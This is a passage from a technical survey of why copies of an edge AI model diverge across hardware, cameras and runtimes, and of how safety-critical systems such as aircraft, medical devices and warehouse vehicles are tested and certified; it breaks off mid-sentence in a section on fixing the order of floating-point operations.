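# Nondeterminism and trust in edge AI: why deployed models diverge and how safety-critical systems are assured

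## What runs on an edge device and why repeatability matters

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on the device that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a data centre. The computer inside a vehicle, an aircraft, an insulin pump or a factory robot reads its own sensors, runs the model and acts on the result. Engineers choose edge AI when a device has to react immediately, keep its data private, save the energy used by radio transmission, or work without a connection (Darvishi, 2026, *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*). Edge devices range from microcontrollers with a few tens of kilobytes of memory to boards with their own graphics processor.

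The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most models in this field are neural networks. They pass an input, such as an image, through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce scores, such as 0.93 for "person" and 0.07 for "no person". Where these scores control machinery that can hurt people, an engineer or outside assessor must first judge from tests whether the model is fit for the job. Those tests are useful only if the model will behave the same way in the field. This is less certain for neural networks on mixed hardware than for ordinary software, for several unrelated reasons that people often group together as "nondeterminism".

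### One model, from training to the vehicle

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless warehouse vehicles, each vehicle has a camera and a detector that looks for people in its path. Half the vehicles use one type of computer board and half use another. Each detector processes 10 images a second, must respond within 100 milliseconds, and runs 2,000 hours a year. Each vehicle therefore processes 72 million images a year, and the fleet processes 72 billion. A fault that affects one image in a million would occur 72,000 times a year across the fleet.

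The detector is trained in a data centre, where chance affects the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) lists the sources of variation: the random numbers used to start training, the shuffling of examples, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training, and the order in which graphics processors add up numbers. Two training runs on the same data therefore usually produce different detectors. With care, engineers can make training repeatable on one platform and one software release, though generally not bit for bit across processor types or framework versions. The variation matters mainly when someone has to rebuild the detector later, because the operator picks one trained detector and copies it to every vehicle in the fleet.

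Developers then convert the model, since the boards usually cannot run the training software. *AIPC* (2026) describes what can change during conversion for Qualcomm chips. If the target platform does not support some of the model's operations, the developer has to substitute equivalents or rewrite part of the network. The conversion tools may also change how data is arranged in memory, which breaks any image-preparation code that relied on the old arrangement.

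Quantization then swaps 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) for 8-bit integers (INT8), which take less memory and run faster. In a simple version the tool picks a scale $s$ and replaces each value $x$ by

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s), \quad -128 \le q \le 127.$$

With $s = 0.02$, the value 0.513 becomes the integer 26, which stands for 0.52, and everything above 2.54 becomes 2.54. The tool picks the scale by running sample images through the network, so samples that do not resemble the real warehouse give a poor scale. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) distinguishes toolchains that quantize during conversion, such as Nvidia's TensorRT, from those that quantize in a separate step, such as Intel's OpenVINO. Two toolchains for two different boards can turn the same trained detector into different sets of integers.

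Some toolchains compile the model into a binary that runs on only one hardware architecture. Others leave the choice of low-level routines, or kernels, to the runtime, the program that executes the model on the device. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, point out that the runtime picks kernels at start-up based on the processor's features. The same file can therefore execute as different arithmetic on two boards. The engineer may not know which arithmetic ran. In one of the paper's trials, the runtime accepted a request for a particular set of kernels without an error, but the records showed that it had used the default set throughout.

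Last, the device adds its own sensor and decision rule. Darvishi warns that a model trained on laboratory recordings can fail when the sensor's mounting, its gain or the device's enclosure changes. A score of 0.6 stops the vehicle if the threshold is 0.5 but not if the threshold is 0.7, so the threshold needs the same testing and version control as the model.

How much these steps cost varies a great deal. The experiments in *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) put four models on Raspberry Pi boards, and the worst affected, a classifier of city sounds, fell from 84.54% accuracy to 81.10%. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, did much better by setting a budget in advance. Their network estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor,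 and they required that the errors from import, quantization, optimization and code generation together stay below a limit:

$$E_\text{Imp} + E_\text{Quant} + E_\text{Opt} + E_\text{Code} \le E_\text{Req}.$$

The error limit was one degree, or about 0.017 in the network's outputs. The mean squared error was 0.0000029, which means a typical error of about 0.0017, a tenth of the limit. However, the code-generation step was assumed to be correct and the final code was run in simulation, so this figure would not reflect a difference between two physical boards.

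### Five things that go by one name

Suppose a vehicle stops for a person on Monday but fails to stop for the same person in the same spot on Tuesday. An engineer might use the word "nondeterminism" for at least five possible causes, which require different repairs.

The detector may give different scores each time it processes the same image on the same board, which is called run-to-run variation. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and some parallel processors do not fix that order. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, in which this made two common operations vary by at most about five millionths.

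Or perhaps Monday's vehicle had one board type and Tuesday's had the other. Each board produces the same output on every run, but the outputs differ between the two boards. This is cross-platform divergence, and repeated runs on a single board will not reveal it.

The answer may also have been correct but late. For the invented fleet, a correct answer after 130 milliseconds is too late to use. Haworth, of the automotive software company Elektrobit, distinguishes determinism in the data domain (what the output is) from determinism in the time domain (when it arrives), and calls variation in timing "jitter". Memory caches and competition for the shared bus both cause jitter. Alcon, Brando and colleagues add in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software* that driving software runs some of its code once for each object in view, so a crowded scene can take longer to process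 than an empty one. Strictly, this is a response to a different input, but it can also cause a missed deadline.

A fourth possibility is that the detector learned something overnight. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper on medical software, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm may give a different result after an update. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI and wants separate assurance methods for each. It worries that a learning system "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

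Finally, the light had shifted a little between Monday's image and Tuesday's, and the detector is sensitive to small changes in its input. Katz, Levy and colleagues note in *DEM* that tiny perturbations can make deep neural networks misclassify their inputs. This can happen even when the model is deterministic, because any rule that turns a continuous score into a yes or a no has a threshold, and a small change can move a score across it. Ordinary rounding, for example, always sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1.

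Networks make the edge easier to reach because their inputs are so large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Imagine a much simplified detector that multiplies each of them by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If every number shifts by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit camera records, and each shift goes in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

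$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

Shifts in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only about 0.0015. Camera noise would therefore rarely flip this detector's answer unless the score was already close to the threshold. An attacker who knew the weights, however, could flip it with changes that no person would notice, and anyone who replayed the altered image would get the same wrong answer each time. But in the field a camera rarely delivers the same image twice, so without a stored copy of the input, an observer cannot tell whether an answer changed because the model is sensitive to small input changes or because its computation is random.

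### What safety engineering takes for granted

Conventional safety engineering developed around software that people write and read. It assumes that an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. It also assumes that repeating a test gives the same result, and that the released item is identical to the one tested.

In aviation, these assumptions even determine where probabilities may be used. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that only hardware, not software, has a numerical limit on how often it may fail. Software developers must instead follow a process that is stricter the more harm an error could do. The reasoning is that software does not wear out, so any error in it was there from the start and will recur whenever the same conditions return.

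| Explanation | Assumption it disturbs | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Tests repeat | Replay one stored image many times on one board |
| Cross-platform divergence | Released item matches tested item | Replay one stored image on both boards |
| Variable timing | Tests repeat, as regards deadlines | Time many runs under realistic load |
| Change through learning | Released item matches tested item, as time passes | Compare the parameters with the released ones |
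| Sensitivity to small input changes | Code that people can trace, and so use to predict untested inputs | Alter a stored image slightly and replay it |

Sensitivity differs from the other entries in that table because it doesn't affect repeatability. Instead, it makes it harder to infer from a tested input how the network will treat similar ones. An engineer can read the branches in hand-written code and argue that a whole range of inputs will get the same treatment, but a network has no such branches to read. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the problem in similar terms, saying that a machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs. This loss of traceability comes from training itself, so it would remain even if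 every board always gave identical outputs on time.

### Are neural networks nondeterministic at all?

Aviation bodies have been inconsistent about whether AI systems are deterministic. In *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a description of its own working group, the European standards organisation EUROCAE says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. But the 2025 presentation by the same working group and its SAE partner treats a deployed model as software that "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Slides from the FAA (2024), the American regulator, state that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms", while the agency's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI.

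Most of this conflict disappears once we specify what is supposed to vary. The word "evolving" suggests models that keep learning, which the slides distinguish from learned ones. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical* attributes the non-determinism to the learning process, where it certainly exists. Darvishi calls the trained model "probabilistic" because it outputs class probabilities, but a fixed formula that gives 0.93 for an input will give 0.93 every time it receives that input. Alcon and colleagues find it paradoxical that the timing of AI-based driving software is so irregular when a network with fixed weights consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which are "inherently quite time deterministic". They also state that the classifiers in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, always report the same class for the same input.

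*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) shows how easily different meanings of "deterministic" are confused. It defines a deterministic system as one that gives the same output for the same input, but then says a trained neural network is not deterministic because its behaviour does not follow directly from its requirements. That is a valid concern about traceability, but it does not affect whether the network gives the same output each time it receives the same input.

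Pai's treatment is the most useful one, because it also explains where the probabilities come from. A trained model that no longer learns is a function $f$, so its errors are systematic: an input that gets a wrong answer once gets it always. Chance enters through the inputs. If $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 when the model answers $x$ wrongly and 0 otherwise, the probability of failure is

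$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

Suppose the invented detector misses every person who kneels in a white coat against white shelving, gets everything else right, and such a scene appears in one image out of 50,000. Its failure probability is then 0.00002, or 1,440 wrong answers per vehicle per year, even though nothing inside the detector is random. All 1,000 vehicles miss the same scenes, so adding a second copy of the detector would not catch the errors.

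Determinism can even make a system more likely to fail. Pai gives the example of an aircraft system that confirms a no-entry sign if it detects the sign in at least 6 of 12 images, with a chance of at most 0.1 of missing it in any one image. If the misses are independent, as Pai assumes and argues, the system overlooks a sign about 5 times in 100,000, which is within the target of 2 in 10,000. But if the aircraft stood still and the 12 images were identical, a deterministic detector would miss the sign in all of them or none, and the chance of overlooking it would be 0.1, or 500 times the target. Images from a moving aircraft fall between these extremes.

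Pai's guarantee applies to the mathematical function, but a real board only approximates that function, so results can still vary between runs and across platforms. Some designers also add randomness on purpose, for instance by drawing the network's weights from a distribution to gauge its uncertainty. Alcon and colleagues consider such modelling of uncertainty essential for reliable networks, even though it introduces new variation in timing. The joint committee's presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so a model that counts as "correct" may still get some images wrong. EUROCAE's phrase therefore fits training, continued learning and certain deployments, but it does not describe every frozen network.

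### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is someone's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is how much reliance the evidence justifies. Scholz and colleagues count safety, security, reliability, privacy, transparency and resilience among the dimensions of trustworthiness. People can trust a system more or less than the evidence justifies. Staff in the hypothetical warehouse who have walked past the vehicles for a year without a scare will probably trust them, even if the vehicles have never encountered a person in a white coat kneeling in an aisle. After one unexplained emergency stop, the same staff may refuse to work nearby, although the logs show that the vehicle worked as intended.

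Repeatability affects how widely test results apply. If the two board types give identical outputs, results from one can count for all 1,000 vehicles. Otherwise, the operator has two detectors to test. A repeatable detector can still be wrong, and if it misses the person in the white coat, it will miss them every time, with bit-identical outputs on both boards.

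## Measuring how far copies of one model differ

Two boards running the same detector on the same stored image might return scores of 0.9300001 and 0.9299998. The difference matters only if a later step depends on the last digits, so an engineer has to decide what counts as "the same answer" before measuring anything.

### What counts as the same answer

The strictest criterion is that every bit of the output matches. A looser criterion lets the scores differ by up to a set tolerance. A third requires only the same safety decision, for example that both vehicles stop. Identical outputs guarantee the same decision if both boards apply the same decision rule. Scores within the tolerance can still lead to different decisions if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

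Copies of a classifier usually need to agree only on the decision. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran an FP32 image classifier on 1,000 images on a Raspberry Pi 5, using two different sets of kernels. Switching kernels changed the output bytes for every image but none of the labels, so a machine that acted only on the labels would have behaved the same with either set.

A control signal, such as a steering angle or a braking force, has no label to compare, so it needs a tolerance. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, uses a common form of the test. For two sets of outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, it requires

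$$\max|y_1 - y_2| \le a + r \max|y_2|,$$

where $a$ is a fixed allowance and $r$ is an allowance that grows with the size of the output. With $a = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, outputs of up to 2 may differ by 0.021. The allowances should come from what the machine can tolerate. The motor-angle network of Scholz and colleagues, for instance, had already used about a tenth of its error limit, so any difference between boards would have to fit into the rest.

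Li's results show why a tolerance chosen out of habit is not very informative. Li ran 168 comparisons at each of four fixed tolerances, from one millionth to one thousandth. At the three strictest, 71.4% passed, and at the loosest, 73.8% passed. Li concludes that fine numerical disturbances are the main cause of failure, but loosening the tolerance a thousandfold eliminated only 4 of the 48 failures, so most of them must have had a larger cause. Two good candidates from Li's list of causes are outputs that arrive in a different order and operations that a platform only partly supports.

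For an audit log, a replay must reproduce the recorded output byte for byte. After an accident, an investigator will want to run the stored image through the model again and get exactly the recorded score. If the log contains 0.501 and the replay gives 0.499, the investigator can't tell whether the log, the model or the board is at fault. An engineer's blog post, *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), makes this point about a car's control system and warns that exact replay requires tracking every software driver version.

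Exact agreement also matters when one device has to reproduce another's calculation. In *MLVC*, Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) describe video compression in which the sending and receiving devices each use a neural network to calculate the same position in a table. A tiny numerical difference can make the two devices select different entries, and the error then spreads to later frames. In the paper's test, an existing system completely corrupted the picture when it compressed a video on an Apple chip and decoded it on an Intel chip.

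### Why the order of additions changes the result

Neural networks consist mostly of long sums, and a computer rounds as it adds. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate the effect with an imaginary computer that keeps only one significant digit. It calculates 7 + 4 − 5 in two ways:

$$(7 + 4) - 5 \to 10 - 5 = 5, \qquad 7 + (4 - 5) = 7 - 1 = 6.$$

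In the first calculation, 11 needs two digits, so it is rounded to 10 and the 1 is lost. FP32 also rounds, but it keeps 24 binary digits, so the error is smaller relative to the number. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, no matter how many times the computer repeats the addition. Adding 1 and 1 first, then adding the resulting 2 to 16,777,216, gives 16,777,218.

Several features of the execution environment determine the order of the additions. One is the width of the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. To add up 16 numbers, a processor that handles four at a time keeps four running totals of four numbers each and then combines them, while one that handles eight at a time keeps eight totals of two numbers each. Schlögl and colleagues compared nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, all with two cores, and found five different outputs for one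 network. The differences in output matched differences in the vector instructions that each generation supports.

The number of cores also affects the output, because each core adds up its own share of the work. Intel's Ice Lake processors gave a different output from the older Skylake ones with two cores, but the same output with four. Schlögl and colleagues attribute the match to each core's share becoming too small for the widest instructions. Two boards with the same processor can therefore give different outputs if one uses more threads.

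Kernels may also use different arithmetic. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, can run as a plain loop, as a matrix multiplication, or with the Winograd method, which transforms the numbers first to save multiplications and rounds at several stages. On graphics processors (GPUs), the software that Schlögl and colleagues tested chose among such methods by timing each one once, just before the first image, so other activity on the machine could change which method it chose. They started the program 33 times on one Nvidia P100, with the same network and the same image, and saw six different sequences of kernels and four different outputs, which would have looked random to someone who saw only the outputs.

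True randomness can arise when parallel tasks add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish. Schlögl and colleagues found no sign of this after controlling for the other causes. But *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares accelerators from several vendors, reports one operation that was repeatable on Nvidia hardware but not on AMD hardware. The operation places values at listed positions in a larger grid. Its results varied when the same position was listed twice, presumably because they then depended on the order in which the two values were placed.

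A new library version can bring new kernels or new rules for choosing among them. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier measurements in which changing Nvidia's library versions alone altered accuracy on the same hardware. However, their own small network produced identical bytes under two versions of its runtime. Schlögl and colleagues kept all versions fixed, so their results do not cover this source of divergence.

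A fixed order would not be enough on some newer chips. Pärnamaa and colleagues ran a test network with a single INT8 layer on chips from Apple, Intel and Qualcomm. No two GPUs or neural processing units (NPUs, accelerators built for neural networks) gave identical outputs. The Apple and Intel NPUs did not multiply exactly as required by IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The NPUs also rounded differently, and one runtime appeared to cut off decimals where the others rounded to the nearest whole number. INT8 gave identical bytes on the ARM processors that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested, so whether INT8 outputs match depends on the chip.

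### Equivalence classes and remaining precision

Schlögl and colleagues measured how many different outputs one model can produce. They put one version of the TensorFlow software, a trained network and its inputs into a container, and ran it on 75 platforms in two commercial clouds and their own laboratory. They then grouped platforms whose outputs were identical to the last byte into equivalence classes, so there would have been only one class if hardware made no difference.

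The 75 platforms formed as many as 26 classes when running ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. The 64 that ran it on an Intel or AMD processor formed up to 16 classes, and the 11 that ran it on an Nvidia GPU formed up to 10. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra describe all 75 as x86 platforms, the Intel and AMD processor family, which hides this difference. A much smaller network with two convolutions produced only three classes on the Intel and AMD processors.

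Outputs on the CPUs never varied from run to run, but they did for 39 of the 99 combinations of GPU platform, network and image. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) also found small floating-point variations on the GPU of a single edge platform and none on its CPU. An engineer whose boards use GPUs should therefore check whether each board repeats its own results before comparing it with another.

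These counts do not transfer directly to edge devices, since Schlögl and colleagues tested mainly cloud servers. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used the runtime's default kernels, four Raspberry Pi boards with three generations of ARM processor formed a single class. Each count also rests on only three images per network, and machines that match on one image can differ on another. In the supplement by Schlögl and colleagues, a 16-core server matched another server of the same generation on two images but matched an older generation on the third.

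*Mind the Gap* covers far more models. Of the 87,840 that ran on every platform, 0.2% gave deviating outputs on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware. These low rates suggest that the comparison ignored ordinary rounding differences, since nearly all the GPUs in the earlier study differed in at least a few bits.

An FP32 number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a 23-bit mantissa that holds its digits. Schlögl and colleagues measure the difference between two outputs by their remaining precision, which is the number of leading mantissa bits on which they agree, from 0 to 23. If two numbers have the same exponent and agree on 15 bits, they differ by less than one part in 32,768. For a whole layer, the researchers use the lowest count among all its values. In the Raspberry Pi trial where every output changed but no label did, the average remaining precision was 15 bits.

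Remaining precision helps locate differences, but it can be a misleading measure of how harmful they are. The number 0.5 and its nearest smaller neighbour in FP32, about 0.49999997, have different exponents and no leading mantissa bits in common, so they score 0 although they are almost equal. Large layers also tend to score lower, because they have more chances for one bad value. In an experiment with single convolutions, remaining precision fell to 0 as the number of multiplications approached 100 million. Engineers should also record the largest absolute difference.

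Rounding differences can shrink as well as grow from layer to layer. Schlögl and colleagues recorded all 60 layers of their ResNet-18, counting each small step as a layer. The outputs already differed after the first convolution, but the remaining precision then rose and fell. It rose after ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero and so erase any difference between them. One convolution even merged two classes.

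### When a difference can change the decision

Schlögl and colleagues found that natural images rarely changed label between platforms. The reason is that most images have a clear winner. Let $a$ be the score of the chosen answer on one board and $b$ the score of the runner-up, so that the decision margin is $a - b$. Suppose that no score moves by more than $d$ on the other board. In the worst case the winner drops by $d$ and the runner-up rises by $d$, so the new scores $a'$ and $b'$ satisfy

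$$a' - b' \ge (a - d) - (b + d) = (a - b) - 2d.$$

If the margin is greater than $2d$, the right-hand side is positive and the winner stays ahead of the runner-up. All other answers started no higher than the runner-up, so they can't overtake the winner either.

When $d = 0.01$, an image with scores of 0.52 and 0.48 has a margin of 0.04, and even in the worst case, where the scores become 0.51 and 0.49, the first is still higher. An image with scores of 0.505 and 0.495 has a margin of only 0.01, so the order of its scores could reverse. If the system instead compares a single score with a threshold, the score only has to be more than $d$ from the threshold for the decision to stay the same.

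Differences between real processors can be much smaller than this. In an example from the conference slides of Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with a score of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. On an ambiguous image found by deliberate search, the Intel processors chose "shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor chose "coat" with 0.49999996.

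Such ambiguous images can differ only slightly from ordinary ones. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for slight changes to medical images that would leave a model's answer correct on one GPU but make it wrong when several GPUs shared the work. With models that process only images, they found such changes for 21% to 43% of images. They used data-centre GPUs and searched with an algorithm, so the figures do not predict how often a camera would capture such an image. The results still matter for security, because an attacker can exploit differences between processors, as *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes.

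The bound has two practical weaknesses. An engineer knows only the largest difference found in tests, and an untested image could produce a larger $d$. Object detectors also make many comparisons before they give an answer. They usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object, keep the box with the highest score and discard the rest. In one of Li's cases, a processor and a GPU agreed to within 0.00001 but ranked the candidate boxes differently, so they kept different ones. The bound applies to each of these comparisons too, and two boxes around the same person often have almost equal scores. In the invented vehicles, this might not affect whether the detector finds a person, but it could affect the position it reports for that person.

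### Adding the camera

All of these comparisons start from identical inputs. In the field, each device takes its own picture, which can cause much larger differences. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed photographs of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app made each phone photograph them, from five angles in all. The researchers then ran every photo through one copy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with fixed parameters.

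They defined an image as unstable if the photo from at least one phone got a correct label and the photo from at least one other phone got a clearly wrong one. Between 14% and 17% of images were unstable, although the accuracy for each phone was similar. To find out why, they varied one part of the process at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 59–64% | 14–17% |
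| JPEG quality setting | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Image file format | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Image-processing software | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system, same stored files | Not reported | 0.6% |

A phone's image processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture, correcting colour and reducing noise along the way. Cidon and colleagues could not swap these processors between phones, so they used two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, as stand-ins. The 14.1% therefore shows that image processing can cause this much instability, but it does not measure how much the real phones' processors caused.

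The last row used a different set of five phones, which all classified the same stored pictures. Two of them gave slightly different results, which Cidon and colleagues traced to how the phones' software decoded JPEG files. The instability disappeared when they used PNG, a lossless format. In this experiment, the steps between the lens and the network affected the results far more than the arithmetic did, though this does not show that the output bytes would match on other phones or newer accelerators.

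Accuracy hides such differences because errors on different images can cancel out in the total. If two boards each make the wrong yes-or-no decision on 1% of images, they may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 2% of them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where two runtimes can have equal accuracy but get different questions right.

The 14–17% should not be read as a general rate for edge AI. The network was right only about 60% of the time, so it probably had many close calls, and adding phones to the comparison can only increase the number of unstable images. As the margin bound suggests, most unstable images had low scores on both sides of the disagreement. But some scored high on one phone and low on another, so a high score on one device does not guarantee that another will agree.

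Cidon and colleagues also tried to reduce the instability by fine-tuning the network, which means training it a little further on new examples. They showed it pairs of photos of the same object and minimised

$$L = L_0 + \alpha L_s,$$

where $L_0$ penalises wrong labels, $L_s$ penalises different internal responses to the two photos, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In the best version, with paired photos from a Samsung phone and an iPhone, 3.91% of images were unstable. The reported reduction of about 75% seems to use the original network as its baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning without $L_s$ already brought the figure down to 7.22%, so the added penalty cut it by a further 46%. Ten iPhone photos per type of object did almost as well as the full set, at 4.22%, which makes the method affordable for a fleet with only a few types of camera.

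Raw images helped less, as converting the raw files from both phones with the same program reduced instability by an average of only 11.5%. Phone makers still often process an image before they release the "raw" version. *SNIC* (2025) describes an iPhone app that switched off every optional processing step, yet the phone smoothed plain areas in its raw images.

More recent datasets with real cameras mostly test how a network copes when the camera's settings or the lighting change. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, with 202,000 photos of images on a screen, taken with varied camera settings and with the lights on or off. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) followed with 192,000 photos of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects were printed images, and the test photos cover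 six kinds of lighting and 27 combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, plus automatic exposures. Such data does not show how often two devices in the same place would disagree.

*Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), which covers phones that estimate how cloudy a water sample is, comes closer to that question. It warns that validation on one phone is not enough to establish performance on another, even with controlled lighting. Its remedy is to photograph the same samples with each device. If the engineer then calibrates one device to match another, the calibration must be tested on different samples from those used to set it, or it will look more accurate than it is.

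### A test procedure for two boards

The procedure below starts with the arithmetic and adds the camera last, so that an engineer can tell which one caused a difference.

1. Fix the inputs. Prepare the test images once on one machine and store the exact numbers that enter the network. On each board, compute a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the inputs and the model file, and check that the hashes match. Avoid storing only JPEG files, because the boards may decode them differently.

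2. Record what actually runs. Log the processor, number of threads, library versions, number format and kernels. Take the kernels from a profiler or from the records of each run, since the requested set may not be the one that ran. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, a white paper from an industrial computer maker, recommends keeping evidence that the accelerator was in use and a record of any fallback to other hardware.

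3. Test each board against itself. Run every image several times and restart the program between some of the runs. If the software picks its kernels at start-up, a thousand runs without a restart could all use the same ones and miss the variation.

4. Compare the boards. For each image, record whether the bytes match, the largest difference in any score, the decision margin and the final decision. Include the steps after the network, such as box selection, and judge the results by the criterion chosen at the start.

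5. Find the source of any difference that matters. Save the output of every layer on both boards and look for the first layer that differs. If it is a convolution, compare the kernels. If the layers agree closely and only the final boxes differ, look at how the software sorts them. Check that saving these outputs does not change the final result, as Schlögl and colleagues did, because it can make the runtime choose different kernels.

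6. Add the sensor path. Photograph the same scene repeatedly with one camera to measure its ordinary noise. Then photograph it with both types of camera, and run both sets of photos on one board. Finally, run each camera with its own board, using the production lens, image processing and compression.

Cidon and colleagues show why the last step needs repeated photos. One of their phones took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". An engineer who doesn't measure this noise within a single device could easily mistake it for a difference between devices.

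### From the test bench to the fleet

The margin bound can turn bench measurements into an estimate for the whole fleet. Suppose that the scores on the two boards of the invented fleet never differ by more than $d = 0.0000005$, and that one image in 100 has a margin below 0.1. If the margins in that range are evenly spread, the share of images with a margin below $2d$ is

$$0.01 \times \frac{0.000001}{0.1} = 10^{-7},$$

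or one in ten million. This is an upper limit, because an image with such a small margin may still get the same answer on both boards. If the boards do disagree on all of them, the fleet's 72 billion images a year will include

$$7.2 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{-7} = 7{,}200$$

on which the answer depends on the type of board.

For a yes-or-no decision, one of the two boards must be wrong on each of these images. Each type is in half the vehicles, so if both halves encounter similar scenes, about 3,600 of the images will reach the board that gets them wrong. Moving the whole fleet to one type of board would not necessarily prevent these errors, because that board would have borderline images of its own. The hypothetical white-coat fault would cause 1.44 million wrong answers a year, 400 times as many.

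Confirming such a low rate by direct comparison takes a long test. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. For a rate of one in ten million, that means 30 million images without a disagreement, or about five weeks of continuous running on each board at 10 images a second. Successive video frames are too similar to count as independent, so a real test would need more varied footage. Measuring margins takes far fewer images, but relies on the margins being evenly spread close to zero.

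Differences between cameras are probably easier to find. If the two camera types led to different decisions on even one scene in 10,000, a test with 30,000 independent scenes would probably reveal it. At that rate, the fleet would process 7.2 million images a year for which the decision depended on the camera type.

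## Making the outputs repeatable

Engineers have four main ways to make copies of a model produce the same bytes. They can put identical hardware and software on every device, fix the order of the floating-point operations, do the arithmetic in integers, or generate plain code so that the device has no kernels to choose from. Each method has drawbacks and works only under certain conditions.

### Pinning the hardware and software

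The most direct method is to give every device the same processor, runtime, libraries, drivers and settings, and then freeze them. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) notes that some systems do this to check an AI computation by repeating it exactly, using fixed kernels and drivers on one type of GPU.

Pinning suits CPUs well, since those that Schlögl and colleagues tested always repeated their own results. On a GPU, the engineer also has to pin the kernels that the software would otherwise choose by timing. The batch size, which is the number of inputs the device processes together, has to stay fixed too. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis changed it, the FP32 outputs of PyTorch, a common AI framework, shifted by about one ten-millionth, although repeated runs with the same batch size were identical.

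The owner of the devices bears the cost of pinning. Owners usually acquire hardware over several years, so a fleet is rarely uniform to begin with. In the hypothetical fleet, pinning would mean replacing the boards in 500 vehicles. Pinning also complicates maintenance, because a security update to a library can include new kernels, and the operator would have to compare the outputs again before installing it.

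### Fixing the order of operations

If the boards have to differ, an engineer can specify the arithmetic itself. Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, distinguish four levels of detail for such a specification in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). The loosest gives only the mathematical formula. The second adds the number format and defines what happens when a result is too large for it. The third lists every addition and multiplication in order, along with the approximations for functions such as the exponential. The strictest also covers what the compiler and processor do with each operation.

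That last level is necessary because two processors can follow the same order and still round differently. For example, a computer that keeps two significant digits would calculate 13 × 13 − 160 by rounding 169 to 170, then subtracting 160 to get 10. Many processors also have a fused instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once, at the end, which would give 9 here. The compiler determines whether the program uses this instruction.

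Matching the trained model bit for bit is expensive. The engineer would have to work out exactly how the training framework calculates and then rebuild it on the device, and the result would be valid for only one version of the framework. Valot and colleagues propose an error budget instead. One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, in scaled units. If no output changes by more than $e$ on the device, the mean absolute error can't grow by more than $e$, so

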